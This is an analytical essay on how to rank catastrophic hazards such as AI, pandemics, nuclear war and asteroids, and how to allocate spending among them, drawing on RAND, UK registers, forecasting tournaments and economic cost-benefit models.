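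AI, pandemics and nuclear war don't get single probabilities, but two natural hazards do get numbers. A supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, and an asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 10 million years. These frequencies can reasonably be compared directly, and the eruption is about 670 times as likely. But its frequency can't be treated as the frequency of a global catastrophe, because scientists know much less about a supereruption's worldwide effects than about its regional ones.

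Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. First, there is too little evidence on many of the hazards, since AI has no precedent and supereruptions have only a few, all ancient. They doubt that structured surveys of experts would fill the gap for very new or poorly understood risks. Second, the hazards come from very different processes. Asteroids struck long before humans existed, people have lived with pandemics for centuries, and AI is a new activity that hasn't yet caused a catastrophe. Comparing them mainly by probability, they write, "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

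They also warn against treating low confidence as low probability. Low confidence means that the current understanding could easily change, in either direction. An official who moves AI to the bottom of the list because "little empirical evidence" appears beside it in the table has misread the table.

The evidence is also more equal across hazards for the worst outcomes than for the events that might lead to them. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in current understanding of how a catastrophe from any of the hazards would lead to the collapse of civilisation or extinction. For example, astronomers can predict when a large asteroid would arrive much better than anyone can predict whether humanity would survive the impact.

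The assessment covers the same four topics for every hazard instead of listing probabilities: how a catastrophe could come about, what harm it would do, how the risk may change over ten years, and what people could do about it. Harm includes damage to ecosystems, governments, economies and human capabilities as well as deaths, so an AI that took power from people without killing them would count. The "storyline" approach of following each hazard step by step shows which links in the causal chain are well understood and where somebody could intervene. Planners can then test a proposed measure by working through the storyline, finding where the measure fails and revising it.

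The assessment's main chart plots the quality of the evidence against the geographic extent of the consequences, from regional to global. It splits the hazards into narrower scenarios, placing AI's effects on existing risks separately from an unaligned artificial general intelligence, and natural pandemics separately from intentional ones. The positions are qualitative judgements. An official can use the chart to choose a type of response, such as detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and research where it isn't, but can't use it to tell which hazard is most probable, because it has no axis for likelihood.

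The strong case against listing a single figure for each hazard in one column doesn't rule out giving ranges. Willis and colleagues gave a range for nuclear war that covers nearly every possible answer. They could have given one for AI too, because the forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had come out more than a year earlier. A range beside a grade for the evidence would have given Congress more of what it asked for in the law, without hiding how little anyone knows.

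### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very low probabilities for well-studied hazards also depend partly on belief. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the risk only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

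The overall risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. Suppose a report puts a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000.

- If the argument is sound: 1 in a million × 0.99 = 0.99 in a million.
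- If the argument is flawed: 1 in 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 in a million.

The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the report's own figure.

A 1 per cent chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to papers in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on them. An argument can also fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If each is 99 per cent reliable, the whole argument is only about 97 per cent reliable. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

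A flaw might mean the true risk is lower than estimated, but an estimate of 1 in a million has almost no room to fall and much room to rise. Moderately high estimates hardly change. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk going from 10 to 10.001 per cent. The correction therefore raises the estimates at the bottom of a ranking and leaves those at the top roughly the same.

The correction can also change the order of the least likely hazards. Suppose a second hazard has an estimated risk of 5 in a million, and the argument behind that estimate has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the risk is again 1 in 1,000. The corrected risk is then about 6 in a million. The second hazard was five times as likely as the one in the first report before the correction, and is about half as likely after it.

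Ten of the eleven parts in a million came from the 1 in 1,000, which is a guess about what would happen if the science were wrong. This weakens the objection to putting AI in the same column as natural hazards, because very small probabilities also rest partly on belief.

Scientists can shrink that part with a second, independent argument. For asteroids, they have both the geological record of past impacts and telescope observations of present-day asteroids. If each line of evidence had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other, both would fail only once in 10,000 cases. The guess would then add 0.1 in a million to the estimate instead of 10. AI forecasters have no comparable second line of evidence, and asking another hundred of them would not provide one, because they have mostly read the same arguments.

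### Where official rankings put AI

Many governments routinely rank hazards, and the UK government publishes its results. Its National Risk Register places 95 risks on a grid of likelihood against impact, each with five levels (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). A future pandemic has a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and the highest impact score, "catastrophic". A nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies has a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent and an impact one level lower. The government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public version, so the grid doesn't cover every nuclear danger.

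AI isn't on the grid because the register covers acute risks, meaning events that call for an emergency response, and the UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It assesses 26 chronic risks separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. According to that document, their systemic and lasting nature makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". Officials instead held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. The AI entry discusses bias, fraud, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and the design of bioweapons, but gives no score for likelihood or impact.

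The entry doesn't cover AI escaping human control. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios, the minister replied that they were in a separate AI risk register held by the science department (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). British officials therefore track pandemics, everyday harms from AI and loss of control in three places, and the public grid doesn't show how loss of control compares with a pandemic.

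This arrangement makes sense for emergency planners, who need to know how many hospital beds or generators to have ready. They use a "reasonable worst-case scenario" that leaves out highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic entry, for example, assumes that up to half the population falls ill, not that everyone dies. The register does not rank extinction risks, but readers who treat it as a list of the gravest dangers will find pandemics near the top and AI missing. They may conclude that AI was judged less dangerous, when it is missing because of how the register classifies risks.

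The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, ranks AI against the older hazards. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 experts rated the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7.

| Risk | Rank over 2 years | Rank over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |
| Infectious diseases | 27th | 22nd |

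In the World Economic Forum's survey, AI ranks below both older hazards over two years and far above them over ten. The Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as distant, or as part of more current risks such as disinformation. The survey groups nuclear war with engineered diseases and chemical weapons. Nuclear war also overlaps with "state-based armed conflict", which ranks 12th over ten years.

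The survey asked respondents to estimate "likely impact (severity)", not probability. Over a ten-year horizon, they ranked online harms two places above biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Few people can believe that online harms would be worse than a nuclear war if both happened, so many respondents presumably discounted severity by likelihood, each in their own way, which means the ranking averages answers to different questions.

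Another question in the same survey gives a different order. When respondents chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4 per cent picked AI, which ranked eighth, and about 1 per cent each picked infectious diseases and the weapons category. A small group that is very worried about AI can raise its rank when everyone names a single risk, but has little effect on an average of 1,300 scores.

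### What likelihood-impact grids get wrong

The British register's format, often called a risk matrix, has known mathematical faults. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

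Placing Ord's estimates on the British grid shows how the grid loses detail. The grid uses a five-year period for non-malicious risks. If Ord's estimates for the century were spread evenly over time, AI would have a likelihood of about 0.5 per cent over five years and fall in the second-lowest band. Every other hazard would fall in the bottom band, below 0.2 per cent. Engineered pandemics and asteroids would therefore get the same likelihood score, although Ord estimates that engineered pandemics are over 30,000 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

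Grids do worst when the more likely hazards are less harmful. Cox calls them "worse than useless" in such cases because choosing at random would give better results. Suppose a simple grid counts a likelihood above 50 per cent as high and more than 500 deaths as high. A hazard with a 70 per cent chance of killing 50 people is high on one scale and low on the other, so it rates as medium. A hazard with a 40 per cent chance of killing 350 people is low on both, so it rates as low. But the expected toll is 35 deaths for the first hazard and 140 for the second. Catastrophes tend to follow this pattern, since deadlier ones are usually rarer.

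The numbering can also mislead. Each likelihood band on the British grid is about five times as high as the one below, but the labels run from 1 to 5, so a risk that scores 4 is about 25 times as likely as one that scores 2, not twice as likely. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested grids of this design on 2,699 people and found that they were not always better than a short paragraph of text. Labels that rose in step with the probabilities (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) helped people understand them.

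The register also estimates the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all other risks over five. A cyberattack with a 4 per cent chance over two years would have nearly a 10 per cent chance over five at the same rate, which would put it in a higher likelihood band.

Sutherland and colleagues note that most of the theoretical criticism concerns grids with numbers on both axes, whereas the British impact scale only ranks its levels. This avoids false precision, but it means nobody can multiply likelihood by impact to check whether the grid ranks the hazards correctly.

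### Why refusing to compare still leaves a ranking

An agency that declines to compare hazards still has to decide what its staff work on. If two hazards would be equally harmful and the agency could work on either equally effectively, then in choosing one it acts as though that hazard is at least as likely as the other. Because the agency hasn't stated this judgement, nobody else can check it.

The RAND assessment contains an implicit ranking of this kind. Willis and colleagues recommend plans and strategies for hazards with adequate evidence, and research to reduce uncertainty about the risks. An agency that followed this advice would prepare first for the best-understood hazards, which may not be the most dangerous. Willis and colleagues recognize this problem, and compare ignoring deeply uncertain risks to searching only under the lamppost. They also recommend adapting plans to uncertainty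 that research cannot remove. But an official with a small budget may well plan only for the hazards that are easy to plan for.

The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that rough probabilities are good enough when the stakes are high. Risk managers commonly have to use numbers that are imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. They have no alternative when a choice is unavoidable, because doing nothing is also a choice. The worse the possible disaster, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

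His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. There were no large trials to settle the matter, but the managers didn't need a precise figure to see that a warning from the people who had designed the part was a reason to delay the launch.

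Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. A rate per flight is hard to apply to AI, because a flight lasts a few hours and the development of AI will go on for decades. The limit also doesn't help rank the hazards, because every risk in Ord's table exceeds it, including asteroids at 1 in a million. Price's argument is a good reason not to dismiss AI risk for lack of firm numbers, and it applies just as well to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

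A common objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could then block any activity by claiming it might cause a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the AI specialists' 3 per cent, but some forecasters in the same tournament gave about 1 in a million. Someone who believes those forecasters can reasonably accept Price's principle and still give AI a low priority.

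### Alternatives to a single ranked list

One option is to rank two hazards only when their ranges don't overlap. For example, each range could span the gap between the superforecasters' median and the specialists' median in the tournament's forecasts for 2100. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the range is 4 to 8 per cent for nuclear war and 0.8 to 3 per cent for engineered pathogens, so nuclear war ranks higher. AI's range, 2.13 to 12 per cent, overlaps with both, so AI can't be ranked against either, but it ranks above natural pathogens, at 0.85 to 1 per cent. For extinction, the ranges for AI (0.38 to 3 per cent) and nuclear war (0.074 to 0.55 per cent) overlap slightly, so the two can't be ranked against each other, but both rank above natural pathogens.

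The result depends on how wide the ranges are. Individual forecasts of extinction by AI ran from about 1 in a million to 37 per cent, even without the most extreme tenth of participants, and ranges that wide would leave almost nothing ranked. Comparing ranges also exaggerates the disagreement about order, because people who gave high figures for one hazard tended to give high figures for the others. Someone who gives 10 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for nuclear war ranks them in the same order as someone who gives 0.1 and 0.02 per cent. It therefore helps to count how many forecasters put each hazard first, as well as to compare the ranges.

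Another option is structured deliberation. A panel could read a summary of each hazard in the same format, rank the hazards privately, discuss their reasons and rank them again. The RAND chapters would make good briefing papers, since they cover the same questions for all six hazards. The panel should include people who know about each hazard and people with no stake in any of them. The panel probably won't agree, since months of debate in the tournament hardly moved either side. But the process would leave a record of which disagreements are about facts and which are about values, such as how much worse extinction is than the death of half of humanity.

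Decision makers can also look for policies that are justified across the whole range of risk estimates. Suppose a government values a life at $10 million, and a $10 billion safety programme would reduce the probability of extinction from AI by a hundredth of its current value, for instance from 3 to 2.97 per cent. The programme is worth funding if it saves more than 1,000 lives in expectation. With eight billion people alive, it does so whenever the current risk is above 1 in 80,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent and the specialists' 3 per cent are both far above this threshold, so both groups should support the programme even though they disagree about the risk.

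A halt to AI development might halve the risk but cost $1,000 trillion in lost income. By the same arithmetic, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.5 per cent. The halt is worthwhile at the specialists' median estimate but not at the superforecasters', so the decision depends on which estimate one accepts. Each policy's effectiveness is also a guess and needs the same test. If the safety programme might reduce the risk by only a ten-thousandth of its initial level, the programme's threshold rises to 1 in 800.

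Some measures make sense even when the evidence is unequal, because they help whatever the cause. The UK Government uses national stockpiles and expert response teams to prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. This works well for pandemics, floods and power cuts, and would be of some use after a distant nuclear war, but it is much less suited to AI. Willis and colleagues list ways to respond to and recover from each hazard, but mark AI "not applicable" because its pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. The measures they do list for loss of control, such as human oversight and the ability to roll back a system, have to be in place beforehand, so a government that funded only all-purpose preparations would do little about that risk.

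## Turning a ranking into a spending decision

Suppose AI carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe this century and engineered pandemics carry 3 per cent, roughly as in Ord's table. Suppose also that a funder's $100 million would remove 0.1 per cent of the AI risk if spent on AI safety, or 1 per cent of the pandemic risk if spent on pandemic defences. The AI spending would lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points (0.1 per cent of 10), and the pandemic spending would lower it by 0.03 points (1 per cent of 3). The funder would therefore reduce existential risk three times as much by spending on pandemic defences, even though AI is the larger risk.

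A ranking by probability compares total risks, but a funder needs to know the marginal value of money, which is how much good an additional sum would do. That also depends on how hard each problem is and how much others already spend on it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual method for estimating marginal value in this field comes from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The careers charity 80,000 Hours developed it further and explains it in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It splits the good done per extra dollar into three factors:

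- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the terms together cancels the middle ones and leaves the good done per extra dollar. If each hazard in the example already receives $1 billion a year, an extra $100 million is a 10 per cent increase for either.

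| Factor | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: risk removed by solving the whole problem | 10 points | 3 points |
| Tractability: share solved by 1% more resources | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Neglectedness: increase in resources from $100 million | 10% | 10% |
| Risk removed | 0.01 points | 0.03 points |

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. An extra dollar does half as much good once total spending has doubled. In the example, an extra dollar would do more good on pandemics until pandemic spending had tripled to $3 billion, with AI spending still at $1 billion. The best division of $4 billion would therefore give AI a quarter of the money, although AI accounts for about three-quarters of the combined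 risk.

The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that past spending is a poor guide to how much good the next dollar will do. If nobody has worked on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase and the formula breaks down. Early groundwork can also make later money more effective. And some problems yield almost no benefit until they are completely solved. The essay's examples include AI alignment, on the assumption that a nearly safe system could still be disastrous. In that case, doubling the research might save nobody if the work is only half done when dangerous systems arrive.

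These are good reasons to look at actual projects before trusting the formula. But a funder with hundreds of possible causes can't investigate them all, and low spending is a reasonable sign of where to look first. Coefficient Giving uses neglectedness this way, preferring causes that get less attention from others "all else equal".

Whoever applies the method can also tilt the result by choosing how broadly to define each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to rank above a broad one, as malaria ranks above global health. Comparing "AI" with "screening orders of synthetic DNA" would have the same fault. Commercial spending complicates the ranking too, since AI companies have their own reasons to build systems that follow instructions, and some of that work improves safety. A funder who leaves this spending out of the neglectedness figure should lower the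 tractability figure, because the companies will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

### When AI wins

The order in the example reverses if any one of several assumptions changes enough.

| Change | AI gain, points | Pandemic gain, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| The AI programme removes 0.5% of the AI risk, not 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| The AI risk is 40%, not 10% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
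| AI safety already receives $200 million, not $1 billion | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| The pandemic risk is 0.5%, not 3% | 0.01 | 0.005 |

AI and pandemics tie if the AI programme removes 0.3 per cent of AI risk, AI risk is 30 per cent, existing AI spending is about $330 million, or pandemic risk is 1 per cent.

Under the original assumptions about effectiveness, the money goes to AI only if its risk is more than ten times the pandemic risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the specialists' median estimates of extinction risk were 3 per cent for AI and 1 per cent for engineered pathogens. Their AI estimate was only three times as high, so the money would go to pandemics. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38 per cent for AI and 0.01 per cent for engineered pathogens. Their AI estimate was 38 times as high, so the money would go to AI, even though they were less worried about AI than the specialists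 were.

According to 80,000 Hours, tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate because it requires prediction rather than measurement. Nobody has observed a programme removing 0.1 per cent of the risk of extinction from AI. A funder may learn more by asking what a particular grant would change than by working out whether the total risk is 3 or 10 per cent.

### Why catastrophes can't be assessed one at a time

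So far the example has treated each programme as a separate purchase. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can lead to bad decisions when the programmes are expensive, because paying for one leaves people poorer when they consider the next.

In their simplest case, two catastrophes will certainly strike at a known future date unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption now and again at that date. Welfare is −1 divided by consumption, summed over the two dates, so values closer to zero are better and a loss hurts more when people are already poor.

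| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Preventing either of two identical catastrophes passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since people would give up as much as 40 per cent of consumption to prevent one and doing so costs only 35 per cent. But they would give up only 60 per cent to prevent both. After giving up 40 per cent for the first, they would give up only a third of what remained for the second, which is less than the 35 per cent it costs. The best choice is therefore to prevent one and accept the other.

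Working down a ranked list can also fail. Martin and Pindyck give an example with one large threat and two smaller ones. Preventing the large threat is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Preventing each smaller one is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. They convert these figures into a utility benefit *B* and a utility cost *K*, and show that the best set of projects has the highest value of:

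(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

The large threat has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and each of the two smaller ones has *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25. Preventing only the large threat scores 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33. Preventing all three scores 1.37. Preventing only the two smaller threats scores 1.41, the highest of any combination. Someone who started at the top of the list would have spent a third of consumption on preventing the large threat, which the best combination leaves out.

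The answer also depends on how strongly people dislike risk. Martin and Pindyck used rough figures for seven threats, which did not include AI. They found that a moderately cautious society should prevent a catastrophic virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. A more cautious society should add the climate catastrophe and drop bioterrorism and storms.

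Most current proposals for AI safety or pandemic defence are too cheap for this to matter much. A programme that costs 0.01 per cent of consumption and is worth several per cent would still pass a cost-benefit test after people had paid for the others. The result matters for measures that would cost a noticeable share of the economy, such as a long halt to AI development. The model assumes that a catastrophe leaves survivors who go on consuming, so it fits a global catastrophe better than extinction.

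### A cost-benefit case for all three hazards

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if it counts only Americans alive today. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's probabilities over a century, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

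They propose a ten-year package that they expect to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of that reduction follows in three steps:

1. With 330 million Americans and at least a five-in-nine chance of death in a catastrophe, the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
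3. If the government pays everything at once and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefits therefore exceed the cost even with cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. The benefits are then over 20 times the cost, if each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent.

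The weak point is the estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like this one and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That judgment is still a guess, and it covers the whole package, so it can't show which hazard should get the next dollar.

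Their itemised costs, which total about $320 billion, allow a rough check on each part. The last column below, calculated from their $646 billion, gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify each part's cost.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Break-even reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defences | about $300 billion | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Nuclear measures | up to $10 billion | about 1 in 65,000 |
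| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | about 1 in 65,000 |

Pandemic defences take about 94 per cent of the money, although AI is the largest of the three risks in the estimates Shulman and Thornley use. Vaccines, protective equipment and a national network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens cost far more than research grants for AI safety. Because the AI spending is smaller, it has to achieve much less to pay for itself.

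The pandemic spending can also be justified without forecasts of unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Reducing their annual probability from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. The same calculation can't be made for AI because there is no past AI disaster on which to base it.

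### Jones's model of spending on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States in effect spent about 4 per cent of GDP, through lost economic activity, in response to a mortality risk from Covid-19 of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile. The US government values a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

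Jones acknowledges that Covid-19 was brief and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. The comparison is also limited because people reduced their risk of infection by staying at home, whereas nobody knows of an equally direct way to turn lost output into safer AI.

His model is more careful than the comparison. In it, a typical person who cares only about their own life decides each year how much to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single extinction risk at the end of a fixed period. Under the baseline assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

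| Assumption | Baseline | Alternative | Best spending with the alternative, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |
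| Weight on future people | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain assumptions, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. Spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. About 65 per cent of the runs gave at least 1 per cent, but a third gave zero. Spending falls to zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, this happens at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

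The zeros also arise because the model leaves out cheap early opportunities. In the baseline, the first 0.01 per cent of a year's GDP, nearly $3 billion, removes only about 0.0035 per cent of the risk. In the example at the start of this section, $100 million removed 0.1 per cent. If a few research or testing programmes are anywhere near that effective, some spending is worthwhile even at a low risk. The highest result, 15.8 per cent of GDP, is about $4.5 trillion a year, and Jones doesn't say what the money would buy. His results are a poor basis for setting a budget, though they are a good argument that a few billion dollars is not obviously too much.

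The model doesn't rank AI against other hazards either. Jones says it could also be applied to asteroids or climate change. But running it separately for AI, pandemics and nuclear war and then adding the three shares of GDP would be the mistake that Martin and Pindyck describe.

### What one safer century is worth

Jones mostly leaves out future generations, as do Shulman and Thornley. Many philosophers who do count them conclude that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that this conclusion fits badly with the belief that the risk is high.

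Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and that every century carries the same extinction risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. The gain is therefore:

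*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, the action adds 2 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries. At 2 per cent, it adds only 0.2 points, but to the chance of reaching a future worth fifty centuries.

Reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points is less valuable when the total risk is higher. Removing one point is worth half a century if the total risk is 2 per cent, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20 per cent. Because *r* includes every hazard, a high continuing risk from nuclear war makes preventing extinction by AI less valuable, since humanity is more likely to die out soon afterwards anyway. In Martin and Pindyck's model, other dangers make prevention more valuable, because they leave survivors poorer and more anxious to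 avoid further losses.

Thorstad's result does not justify spending little. With a population of eight billion, removing 0.1 per cent of this century's risk would be worth about 800 million years of life. He denies only that this value must outweigh every other priority, such as reducing poverty.

The result holds only if the risk stays constant. Carl Sagan and Ord have suggested that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. Thorstad calculates how much removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth if the risk were 20 per cent a century during that period and then dropped permanently.

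| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The action is worth up to 1,600 times as much as under constant risk, but only if the danger is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts both conditions. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. He finds appeals to growing human wisdom too vague to justify expecting such a large fall in risk. He leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for instance by putting one actor in control of all the other hazards.

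That possibility is central to the reply in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. The essay treats nuclear war as a continuing danger, but superintelligent AI as one that humanity may face only once. If people survive that danger, it may largely disappear, and a benevolent system might suppress the other risks too. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that even a small chance of lasting safety keeps the expected value of the future very large.

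The arithmetic supports them, given their premise. If the case worth 160 centuries has a 5 per cent chance and constant risk has a 95 per cent chance, the average is about eight centuries, 80 times Thorstad's figure for constant risk. But when a reader asked why *Extinction risk and longtermism* put the chance at 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the author replied that it was "just my subjective judgement". At 0.5 per cent, the average falls below one century.

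A percentage point of extinction risk removed this century has the same value whichever hazard it comes from, so this dispute doesn't change how extinction risks rank against each other. It does change the priority given to hazards that would kill many people but probably not everyone. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect that a government focused on the distant future would move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics, while one focused on people alive today would keep more of it on nuclear risk.

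### Small reductions and huge stakes

Pascal's mugging is a problem for spending decisions too, because large enough stakes can justify almost any project. Suppose a project reduces the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, it saves 0.008 lives in expectation, which is worth $80,000 at $10 million a life. The project would be worth $100 billion if we counted 10 million billion possible future people, because it would then save 10,000 lives in expectation.

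Shulman and Thornley accept the objection for government policy. A state that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have reason to build sealed underground colonies, pay scientists to abandon slightly risky research, and cut pensions and medical care to fund both, which voters would not tolerate. They propose that governments instead fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test for present people. They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures pass the test and later ones add less and less.

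They illustrate the diminishing effect with an engineered pathogen. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that one infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. If safer laboratories would halve the first chance and better monitoring would halve the second, whichever measure is adopted first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes only 0.25.

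Their policy limits the stakes, but it doesn't stop applicants from claiming small reductions in risk that nobody can check afterwards. With eight billion lives at risk, a claimed reduction of 0.1 per cent can justify a very large grant. Gowers calculated that such a reduction would save eight million lives, but he presented it as an "if", and he was discussing a new institute for mathematicians whose effect on AI risk is unknown. A funder can reasonably ask applicants which step towards catastrophe their project would block, how often it would work and whether someone else would do the same work anyway. If they can't answer, the funder has no good reason to accept the 0.1 per cent figure, however serious the risk.

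### Who gets to decide

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised a different objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk relies on a "techno-utopian approach", a moral outlook that few people share. It combines hopes for a technologically transformed humanity with the view that the number of future lives matters enormously. They objected that a small group with this outlook has defined the risks, sorted them into categories and recommended responses that would affect everyone. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of why that would be bad, to bring in a wider range of people, and to make policy recommendations more democratic.

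Shulman and Thornley's approach addresses part of this objection. They base the value of a life on how much money ordinary Americans accept for taking small risks, mostly through wages in dangerous jobs, rather than on a philosopher's view of the future. They also say that people who care about the distant future should persuade their fellow citizens rather than press governments to do more than citizens want. If Americans became willing to pay an average of $5 a year for future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on measures such as refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could shelter and later rebuild.

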